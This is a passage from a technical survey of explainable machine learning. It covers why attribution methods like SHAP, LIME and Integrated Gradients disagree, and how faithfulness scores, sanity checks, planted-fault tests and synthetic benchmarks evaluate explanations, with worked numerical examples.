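Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two proposed measuring fidelity. The paper's widely quoted figure of 86% combines the first two groups, which make up 12 of the 14 people. It is good evidence that these participants had no standard practice, but weak evidence of how common each response is. The people who supply explanations can also make them misleading on purpose, so users have another reason to want something better than a favourite method.

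### What agreement and disagreement are worth

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds the same problem in a current application, comparing overall SHAP and LIME feature rankings for a credit-risk model. The methods share eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, outright home ownership, is only eleventh for SHAP. For the eight shared features, one standard measure of rank correlation is about 0.43, which is not statistically significant. With so few features, only a strong correlation would be significant, so the degree of agreement remains quite uncertain. The paper advises against averaging the rankings, because the average would be a third ranking that neither method supports. The bottom row of the loan table above has the same defect.

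*XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, also shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME differing in the size and direction of some effects. Its case studies treat agreement across methods as the most informative result. Agreement is a sensible guide to where to look first, but it can come from shared assumptions. In the opening example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients (averaged over the same baseline) agree perfectly, both giving 0 to all three models, but this does not show which way the output moves.

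Some researchers try to remove the disagreement between explanation methods. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes it to how methods treat interactions and correlated features, and divides the data into regions where these matter less. In Goldstein and colleagues' example, splitting the cases at X3 = 0 leaves a straight line for X2 in each region, so it no longer matters how a method treats that interaction. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree, with an adjustable setting for how much they disagree. This may usefully produce a simpler model, but it can't show that an explanation of the original model was right.

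Sarpong and Commey suggest that before drawing any conclusion from a disagreement between two explanation methods, the user should confirm that both explain the same output with the same features, compare their baselines and their treatment of missing features, and measure the sampling error of each. They count a difference as substantive only if it remains after these checks. They also argue that disagreement between methods with different settings reflects the settings and not the model.

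When two explanation methods disagree, a user who understands what each one computes can learn more from the disagreement than from either result alone. For the function 1 − e^(−5x), with a case at x = 1 and a baseline of 0, the gradient at the case times the distance from the baseline is 0.034, while Integrated Gradients gives 0.993. The two would be equal for a straight line, so the gap proves that the function is curved between these points. The user can also infer that raising x from 0 to 1 increased the output a great deal, but that the effect had nearly levelled off by x = 1.

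Explanations can also differ between models that seem to behave alike. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different types of model whose predictions agree, and finds that the type of model affects the attributions. *Signal or noise?* studies networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds were all accurate, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was 0.52, and only 0.57 even for recognising the heart's normal rhythm.

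The electrocardiogram paper treats this as a failure of consistency, because models that compute the same function should receive similar attributions. But accurate networks can compute different functions. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, the models f = x1 and f = x2 return the same output for every real case, and marginal Shapley values correctly credit x1 in the first and x2 in the second. The maps may vary because they are noisy, or because they accurately describe networks that learned to use different parts of the signal. In either case, a cardiologist can't rely on one network's map to learn which part of the heartbeat reveals a disease.

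## Do faithfulness scores measure faithfulness?

The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed had no standard way to choose between conflicting explanations. Faithfulness scores are meant to provide one. A program computes such a score by changing the input in a way that should affect the output if the explanation is right, then checking whether the output changes as expected. This doesn't require knowing the correct explanation, so researchers can score thousands of explanations with little effort. But Sarpong and Commey report that researchers evaluating attribution methods on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is the most faithful.

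### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion are the standard scores for attributions on images. Deletion replaces the features with a reference value, such as a black pixel, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. Insertion starts from the reference and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, write each score as an average over K steps:

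deletion = (1/K) × Σ_q s(x with the top fraction q replaced)

insertion = (1/K) × Σ_q s(x with the bottom fraction q replaced)

Here, s is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of "dog". A good explanation has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

The method also works on the rejected loan applicant, using the number of points by which she falls short of a reference applicant. Her Shapley values rank her features as income, debt, years when the reference is the average applicant, and as debt, years, income when it is the debt-free applicant.

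| Reference values used for removal | Order of removal | Shortfall at each step | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | Income, debt, years | 58, 18, 8, 0 | 21 |
| Average applicant | Debt, years, income | 58, 38, 30, 0 | 31.5 |
| Debt-free applicant | Income, debt, years | 48, 48, 8, 0 | 26 |
| Debt-free applicant | Debt, years, income | 48, 8, 0, 0 | 14 |

Each attribution scores better when the test uses the same baseline as the attribution, and insertion gives the same two rankings. Both attributions are exact, so the scores reflect only which baseline each one used. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that scores based on perturbation may simply encode a preference for particular explanation methods, and this table is a small example.

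### Necessary words and sufficient words

Some explanations only pick out a set of features, R, without ranking them. DeYoung and colleagues (2020) introduced two scores for such sets in ERASER, a benchmark for language models:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R only)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when R is missing, and a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when everything except R is missing, and a low value is good. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a fully sufficient set scores zero.

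*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), which is unrelated to ICE curves, gives the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". A model assigns this text a 0.78 probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability drops to 0.72, and this drop of 0.06 is the sufficiency of those two words.

The two scores can rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a text contains the words "truly" (a), "superb" (c) and "brilliant" (d), and the model is:

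s = [c or d present] × (0.5 + 0.5 × [a present])

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The model returns 0 if the text contains neither word of praise and 0.5 if it contains one or both. Adding "truly" doubles the result, so the model returns 1 for the full text.

| Explanation | Output with only this word | Output without this word | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
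|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "truly" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

"Superb" has the better sufficiency score and "truly" has the better comprehensiveness score, and both columns are correct. "Superb" alone produces half the output, but the model can produce the same output without it because "brilliant" has the same effect. "Truly" has no effect on its own, but no other word can replace it.

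The conflict remains for two-word explanations. "Truly" and "superb" have a perfect sufficiency of 0, while "superb" and "brilliant" have a perfect comprehensiveness of 1. All three words together score perfectly on both, but that explanation merely repeats the input. A fair comparison therefore has to use explanations of the same length. DeYoung and colleagues also average each score over several lengths, from the top 1% of a text's tokens (words or parts of words) to the top 50%.

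### Predicting the size of a change

Yeh and colleagues (2019) proposed a stricter test for attributions, called infidelity. An attribution should predict how much the output changes when the input does. If I is a perturbation and φ holds the attribution's effect per unit of each feature, then:

infidelity = average over I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Lower infidelity is better, but the score depends on which perturbations the researcher chooses. In the loan model, the gradient gives effects of 2, −2 and 2 per unit of income, debt and years. Dividing the Shapley values of −35, −15 and −8 by the applicant's difference from the average applicant on each feature gives per-unit effects of 1.75, −1.5 and 2.

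| Perturbations | Infidelity of the gradient | Infidelity of the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Move one feature at a time to the average | 0 | 16.7 |
| Move all three to the average together | 100 | 0 |

When only her income rises to 40, her score rises by 40 points, as the gradient predicts, while the Shapley values predict 35. When all three features change, the Shapley values are exact by construction, and the gradient overshoots by 10 points, as before.

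In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all conflict at once. They construct a model with four on–off features and compare three attributions for the same output, each of which is best on a different score. The model behaves normally, in that switching a feature on never lowers its output.

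### Lost information or a strange input?

Removal can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Deleting most of a review might leave "gorgeous seductive", which is unlike the text the model learned from. If the output then drops, the model may have lost information it relied on or may be responding badly to broken text, and the scores can't separate these causes. Unrealistic inputs also affect SHAP and partial dependence plots, but here they affect the test meant to catch bad explanations.

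The way tokens are removed can change a faithfulness score greatly. Basu and Chakraborty tested explanations of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 100 short film reviews. They kept the tokens that an explanation ranked highest, removed the rest, and compared the result with keeping random tokens. Explanations based on attention (the weight that the model gives each token while processing the others) beat random tokens 59.8% of the time when they deleted the unwanted tokens, but only 12.9% of the time when they replaced them with a placeholder for an unknown word. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the drop to degenerate outputs on masked text.

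### Retraining after removal

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed one solution in 2019, a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with these pixels replaced, a loss of accuracy should mean that the original pixels contained information about the answer.

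But the retrained model is not the model being explained. It can use a correlated feature in place of the removed one, as in Hooker and Mentch's retraining tests. If x1 and x2 are always equal and the original model uses only x1, removing x1 does not reduce the new model's accuracy, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible result. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If an attribution method always highlights the whole dog, removing those pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, and the new model can learn to recognise its outline.

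Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Comparing six attribution methods at five levels of removal means training 30 models. F-Fidelity, a more recent method, only fine-tunes the existing model on perturbed inputs. Basu and Chakraborty estimate that this still takes hours for each data set. They also object that it evaluates the fine-tuned model, which has learned to handle missing inputs, when an auditor needs to know about the model in use.

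### Training on inputs with gaps

If developers train a model on incomplete inputs from the start, the model they test is also the model they use. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with the language model Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. During training, they replaced a random share of the tokens in each block of text, from none to all, with a mask token, and the model learned to restore the originals. Inputs with missing words therefore resemble its training data. Madsen and other colleagues had earlier fine-tuned a finished model on incomplete inputs.

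Faithfulness can be split into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the importance scores predict a change's effect to within a stated tolerance. Validity means that the model has been trained on changes of that kind. Masked training addresses validity well, but agreement still has to be measured.

Training with masked tokens doesn't completely settle validity either. Training masks tokens at random, but a faithfulness test removes the most important ones together, a pattern that random masking rarely produces in a long text. Steerling's input attributions use Integrated Gradients with the mask as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues describe the path from mask to token as a series of states the model was trained on, but the model was trained only on the two ends of that path, not on the blends in between.

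The model also learns to predict masked tokens from their neighbours, so masking a predictable word may barely change the output, even if the model relies on that word whenever it is present. Similarly, the conditional Shapley value divides credit among features that carry the same information.

Training with masking seems to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because Steerling also has a built-in layer of human-readable concepts and was trained on different data. The approach also can't help explain a model that has already been trained.

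### Comparing with random explanations

Another approach leaves the model alone and compares each explanation with chance. Basu and Chakraborty do this in three steps:

1. Keep the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest, remove the rest, and measure how much of the output survives.
2. Do the same for 50 random sets with the same number of tokens.
3. Report the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

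Damage from the removal itself affects the random sets too, so much of it cancels out. The amount that survives is:

retention = (s(R only) − s(empty text)) / (s(x) − s(empty text))

In the film example, the model returns 0.50 for an empty text, so "gorgeous" and "seductive" retain (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the output. If they beat 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

Basu and Chakraborty treat beating 92% of random sets as strong evidence of faithfulness, but for a single explanation that result is not significant at the usual 5% level. Their p-value is the number of random sets that do at least as well as the explanation, plus one, divided by 51. At 92%, four of the 50 random sets do at least as well, so the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10. An explanation has to beat at least 49 of the 50 to pass the 5% level.

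Averages over many texts are more informative. The study covered seven language models and four English tasks, with attention and gradients as explanations and 500 texts per task, for a total of 56 combinations. In 18 of them, the average win rate under deletion was below 50%, so random tokens did better than the explanation. Gradients account for 14 of the 18, often because they ranked words like "a" at the start of a sentence highest. Six of the 18 averages are between 47% and 50%, which could be noise, but the lowest is 29.5%.

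Comparing an explanation with random selections can also show that its raw score is misleading. In a further 120 tests, the explanations picked out steps in a model's written reasoning. Comprehensiveness and the win rate, which is the share of random selections an explanation beats, led to different verdicts in 53 tests, and in 49 of those only comprehensiveness was favourable. In one case, comprehensiveness was 0.86 although the explanation beat only 20% of random selections, because removing almost any steps would have lowered the output.

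The choice of removal method still matters when scores are compared with random baselines. Basu and Chakraborty repeated their tests, filling the gaps with words from other texts after filtering out words that would give away the answer. For Llama 3.2, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate for attention fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. This was an extreme case, as the median difference on short texts was 1.7 percentage points, and changing the method moved only 5 of 28 attention results across the researchers' 55% threshold for positive evidence. On long film reviews, filling the gaps usually gave higher win rates than deletion did.

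One study recommends using at least two removal methods and treating any difference between their results as uncertainty. This is sensible, but the evidence that scores are reliable when the methods agree is thin. It includes four cases in which the gradient highlighted "a" instead of a word like "gorgeous", and both removal methods gave a win rate of 0%. Those explanations were assumed to be wrong because they look wrong to a person, yet the same study finds practically no correlation between win rates and agreement with the words that people highlight.

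The method needs about 50 times as much computation as a single score, although testing one model on one data set takes only about 15 minutes. It also can't resolve the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because a better raw score can never produce a lower win rate for the same text and explanation length. If "superb" and "truly" were each compared with random single words, "superb" would still be ahead on sufficiency and "truly" on comprehensiveness.

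### A high score by another route

An explanation can score higher than every random alternative and still be wrong about how the model reached its original output. Zhang and McMillan demonstrated this by searching for image maps with the highest insertion scores. Their program adjusts a mask to raise the model's output while keeping a fixed share of the image. It repeats this for several shares, makes each smaller mask fit inside the next larger one, and averages the masks into one map.

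These maps had the highest insertion scores on every network in the study, but they were fragmented and noisy. The same search could also make a network predict the target class from an entirely black image, which contains no evidence for any class.

To find out where the high scores came from, the researchers tested the networks' internal channels. A convolutional network has hundreds or thousands of channels in its later layers, each detecting a feature across the image. Starting from the original image, the researchers switched off the channel whose removal most reduced the probability of the predicted class, then the next, until the probability had fallen by half. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The maps kept about 79% to 82% of their insertion scores.

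By construction, the full image had lost at least half its probability at that point, so the partly restored images depended much less on those channels than the full image did. The highlighted pixels did control the output, but largely through internal features that hadn't produced the original prediction. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting.

Whether this counts against the maps depends on what they are supposed to show. A high insertion score is direct evidence that the highlighted pixels are enough to produce the output, but poor evidence that those pixels led the network to its original prediction.

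Most attribution methods don't optimise the insertion score, so they may be less affected. However, a researcher who tries many methods and settings and keeps the one with the highest insertion score is also optimising it, though less strongly.

ClipGrad, the proposed remedy, blocks any step in the search that would move an internal feature further from its value on the original image. The strictest version stays closest to the original computation, but a looser version keeps more of the insertion score, which suggests that some of the extra score came from rerouting. Both ClipGrad and the channel test require access to the inside of the network, so someone who can only query the model can't use them.

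### Recovering the output from real cases

Rawal and colleagues avoid altered inputs altogether. Their score, AXE, measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output:

1. Take the n highest-ranked features.
2. Find the real cases that are closest to this one on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's decision for this case from its decisions for those neighbours.
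4. Count how often the prediction is right over all cases.

If an explanation lists debt as the most important factor in a loan applicant's rejection, AXE looks up applicants with similar debts. If the lender rejected most of them too, debt alone is enough to predict the decision.

AXE follows three principles: a score should allow the best explanation to differ from case to case, allow it to differ from model to model, and ignore how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. The last principle matters when somebody tries to hide discrimination by building a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. AXE never queries the model on artificial applicants, so this trick doesn't affect it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that AXE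 detected the resulting false explanations every time.

AXE's drawback is that it measures whether a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. If x1 and x2 are always equal and the model uses only x1, an explanation that names x2 gets the same score as one that names x1. An auditor would face this problem if applicants' postcodes predicted a model's decisions as well as their race did. AXE couldn't show which of the two the model used, so its perfect detection rate probably wouldn't hold there.

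The same limit affects the follow-up's main subject, Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that perform about equally well. Rawal and colleagues want explanations to reveal how such models differ, and AXE can help when the models' outputs differ on some real cases. If two models give the same output for every real case, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both, however differently they work inside. Deletion or infidelity might tell them apart, but only by using the unrealistic inputs that AXE was designed to avoid.

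### Bad measurements or an unfinished definition?

Tomsett and colleagues (2020) tested the scores themselves, using reliability tests from psychology, where answers to different questions about one trait should be consistent. They found that scores for image attributions don't all measure the same notion of fidelity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) concluded that some scores "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

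Shanklin and colleagues diagnose the problem differently, by rebuilding eight scores from three choices: which inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. The table breaks down the scores in this section by the same three choices.

| Score | Inputs compared with the original | What counts in the explanation's favour | Combination |
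|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without R | A large fall in output | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | R only | Little or no fall | One comparison |
| Deletion | The input without its top features, for several cut-offs | A large fall | Average |
| Insertion | The top features only, for several cut-offs | A high output | Average |
| Infidelity | The input after each perturbation | A change close to the predicted one | Average squared error |

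ROAR doesn't fit this scheme, because it changes the model as well as the inputs.

They argue that the scores disagree because "accurately represents the model" is an incomplete requirement, and each score is based on a different interpretation of it. A set of highlighted words can be judged accurate only once it is read as a definite claim. It could mean that the output depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it. An attribution could be a prediction of how changing each feature would affect the output, a ranking of the features, or just a way to select the top few. The purpose of the explanation has to determine which meaning is intended.

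The three-word text strongly supports this view. The formula is known and both calculations are exact, so measurement error can't explain why "superb" and "truly" swap places. More data or a better estimator wouldn't prevent the swap.

But one of Shanklin and colleagues' arguments against the measurement view is weak. They point out that their scheme reproduces each score exactly, and infer that the scores differ in what they define, not in how well they measure it. However, any formula reproduces itself. A badly calibrated thermometer also defines a quantity exactly, its own reading, yet it is a bad measure of temperature. Shanklin and colleagues also allow that some choices, such as the reference value for a missing feature, could be matters of measurement in some settings.

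Writing an explanation's claim as a full sentence helps to show which of the two diagnoses applies. For "superb", the claim "this word is enough for half the output" is true, but "the output depends on this word" is false. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores are correct on both points, so only the definition was incomplete. In the case where comprehensiveness was 0.86, most random selections scored at least as well, so the claim "the output depends on these steps in particular" was false despite the high score. Here the score is a bad measure of the claim most readers would have in mind.

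The GPT-2 result supports the same conclusion. Both tests evaluated the claim that the highlighted words carry more of the model's evidence than random words do. Win rates of 59.8% and 12.9% can't both be accurate measures of this, so at least one way of removing words poorly approximates their absence.

Writing the loan applicant's explanation as a full sentence also makes clear which reference a deletion test should use. "Income accounts for most of the gap between her and the average applicant" compares her with the average applicant, so the test has to replace her values with the average applicant's. The same explanation scored worse in the test that used the debt-free applicant because that test checked a different claim.

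## Can explanation methods be tested on models whose workings are known?

Researchers use faithfulness scores to evaluate explanations of models that nobody understands. They can also test explanation methods on models they have set up to know something about. They scramble a trained network, train one to rely on a shortcut, or generate the data from a formula, and then check whether the explanation reflects what they did. Their knowledge of the model is usually still partial. For example, if they paste a hospital tag onto the X-rays of one class and confirm that the network responds to it, they know that the tag matters but not what else does.

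### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested a minimum requirement for an explanation, that it depends on the model. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers (the numbers that training adjusts) with random ones, working cumulatively from the output layer towards the input. After each step they redrew the attribution map and compared it with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. Randomising destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same can't be describing that learning.

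In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than chance, because the shuffled labels were unrelated to the images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces much cleaner pictures. Its map of a bird hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model.

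The bird's outline stayed visible in the Integrated Gradients map after the researchers had randomised several layers. The map's rank correlation with the original also stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient for each pixel by that pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image itself remains visible in the map.

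### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to one of the similarity measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares two maps patch by patch, and one of its factors is:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within the patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two maps with a covariance of 0.5 score 1.01/2.01, or 0.50. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about 0 and score 0.01/2.01, or 0.005. Low similarity counts as a pass, so a method that returned fresh noise every time, regardless of the model, would do very well. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well.

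Binder and colleagues also point out that an accurate map should stay partly the same when the upper layers' weights are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of an image, no layer above them can use it, whether its weights are trained or random. In their own tests, which hid parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did much better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Hiding parts of an image has its own problems, but this ranking is the reverse of the one from the randomization test, so neither can be trusted on its own.

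The choice of images also affects these tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that standard test images show one object in the centre. Maps from an untrained and a trained network may both outline that object, the first because the image contains little else and the second because the object is the correct answer. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The untrained network's map highlighted both objects. After training, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso.

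Guided Backpropagation can therefore respond to what a network has learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that a failure applies to a particular combination of method, network and task. That is fair, but it doesn't make Guided Backpropagation safe to rely on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, repeated the test on another network and found that Guided Backpropagation and several related methods barely responded to its higher layers. These methods are also very commonly used on photographs of single objects.

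Researchers still run the test on new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and suggests that the highlighted regions are therefore the ones its model uses. The test can't support that conclusion, because although a faithful method has to respond when the model changes in a way that matters, a method that gives wrong explanations can respond too. The gradient for the rejected loan applicant is 2, −2 and 2 for income, debt and years. A faulty program that reversed every sign would return −2, 2 and −2, which implies that more debt would have helped her. If someone randomised the lender's model, both lists would change by the same amount and pass the test equally well.

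### Planting a fault

In their debugging study, Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks with deliberate faults. One was trained on images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to rely on the background. The researchers then compared each explanation method's maps with a mask covering only the background. On SSIM, a measure of image similarity, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08.

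In a looser comparison, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and one of the two that had just failed scored highest. But the researchers had weighted this second mask by an attribution of the background without the animal. A method can therefore score well by treating the background the same way twice, which is weaker evidence than matching an independent answer.

The researchers also tested mislabelling as a fault. They flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps of the same image from networks trained with its correct and incorrect labels. The maps were very similar, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99, so they would be of little use for finding mislabelled examples. They could still be faithful, because a network that has learned to label a particular dog as a bird may still base that label on the pixels showing the dog.

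Visual similarity was misleading in another test, on small pictures of clothes. Gradient maps from a network trained on clothes and from one trained on handwritten digits had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was 0.001.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw images, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Participants firmly rejected models with flipped labels or randomised weights, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. The researchers accept that this may not carry over to subjects where users have no expertise.

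### Confirming a suspicion or finding a surprise

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user, unlike the researchers in those tests, doesn't know where to look. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

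To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they took images that it assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how many switched to the target class. A network counted as faulty if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did so for every signal. These are the SSIM scores for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
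|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty network against normal network, both on an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods can help to confirm a suspicion about the tag. The second row shows a risk of false alarms, because the maps also resemble the tag when the network ignores it. For the dog photographs, the gradient scored 0.71 with the faulty network and 0.76 with the normal one, although the faulty network should score higher. SSIM may inflate both figures, because the formula gives 1 for any patch where both maps are blank and the variances and covariance are all zero. Two mostly empty maps therefore score as similar whatever they highlight.

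The third row represents a user who doesn't suspect the tag and examines X-rays without one. Guided Backpropagation produces much the same map for a faulty network as for a normal one. The other two methods produce different maps for the two networks, but the user has only one network, so she can't make the comparison. Even sound networks can have quite different maps, as the electrocardiogram study found. The maps also can't highlight the tag, because these X-rays don't contain it.

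The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who suspected it.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. One explanation was TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user supplies as example images. Another ranked the training images by their influence on the prediction. The table shows the median willingness to recommend each model, from 1 to 5:

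| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had TCAV and knew about the possible shortcuts rejected the faulty model. The researchers conclude that no method was effective for people who hadn't been told about the shortcuts. But SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower the uninformed participants' median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. That drop might prompt a careful team to investigate further, but a rating of 3 wouldn't stop a release.

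Explanations have exposed unexpected shortcuts elsewhere, such as the laterality markers on chest X-rays and the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. In both cases the researchers could see the shortcut in the ordinary inputs they examined and could tell that it was irrelevant. The hospital tag would be just as easy to notice if the user happened to look at tagged images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this.

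### Building the answer key

Planting a fault in a network gives researchers one known fact about it, while synthetic benchmarks are designed to specify the correct importance of every part of the input.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) consists of 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species, which differ in their beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Since a program draws the birds, it can draw the same bird without its beak and fill in the background that the beak had covered. Then:

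importance of the beak = output for the whole bird − output for the bird without its beak

The training images include birds with missing parts, so a beakless bird isn't an unusual input. The answer key comes from the network's own responses, so it still applies if the network has learned the species badly. Like comprehensiveness, though, it assigns no importance to parts that can substitute for each other.

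Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this approach to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into silhouettes, then traced each outline as a sequence of distances from its centre. They also created a table with three features. The scores below measure the overlap between an explanation and the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match. The RISE method hides random parts of the input and records the output.

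| Method | Silhouettes | Outlines as sequences | Table with three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.007 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |

Even when the correct explanation is known, the ranking of methods depends on the measure used. LIME had the lowest overlap on silhouettes but scored highest on a second measure, which tests whether the highlighted pixels are more important than randomly chosen ones. It scored 0.93 there, while the gradient scored 0.50, which is chance level. LIME first split each image into regions, which separated the bird from the background, but it then divided importance incorrectly among the parts of the bird.

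The gradient's 0.98 on the table also needs some caution. The researchers defined a feature's importance as the change in output when it falls by a hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Their labels depended on whether this sum exceeded 0.6:

0.5 × sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 × sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 × sin(πx₃/2)

Suppose x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, leaving x₃ aside. If each feature falls by a hundredth, x₂ accounts for about 98% of the combined change in the sum, because the first sine curve is flat at x₁ = 1. If each falls to zero, x₁ accounts for about 74%. Integrated Gradients, with the zero baseline used in this study, measures something close to the second share. So even when the formula is fully known, anyone testing an explanation method still has to choose which kind of change the correct answer should be based on.

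### More features and stronger correlations

Synthetic data also let researchers change one property at a time. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) kept the relationship between two features and the outcome fixed and raised only the correlation between the features. The SHAP values shrank because more cases now had features of the same sign, which raised the average prediction that SHAP uses as its baseline. The paper calls this an artefact of the baseline, since the model hadn't learned any new bias.

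*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, which draws its features from known distributions. A program can therefore compute a trained model's exact conditional Shapley values, without a second model to estimate missing feature values, and correlate them with an explanation's scores. This test suits methods that try to estimate Shapley values, but it penalizes gradients because they measure something different.

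Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) used XAI-Bench to test five explanation methods while varying the number of features and their correlation. They report in a conference abstract that correlation affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. MAPLE, which fits local linear models using tree ensembles, outperformed Shapley-based methods when correlation was high. Quality fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME. The abstract gives no scores, so the size of these effects is unclear.

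It also says that exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features. FunnyBirds avoids this limit by scoring five parts instead of thousands of pixels.

Grouping may also explain KernelSHAP's score of 0.007 on the outlines, since it treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature. A related method that used the same kind of reference data but scored windows covering a tenth of the sequence reached 0.42. The answer key favours windows because it assigns importance to whole parts of the bird, but the gap is large enough to suggest that scoring so many points separately also lowered KernelSHAP's score.

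### From the constructed case to the real one

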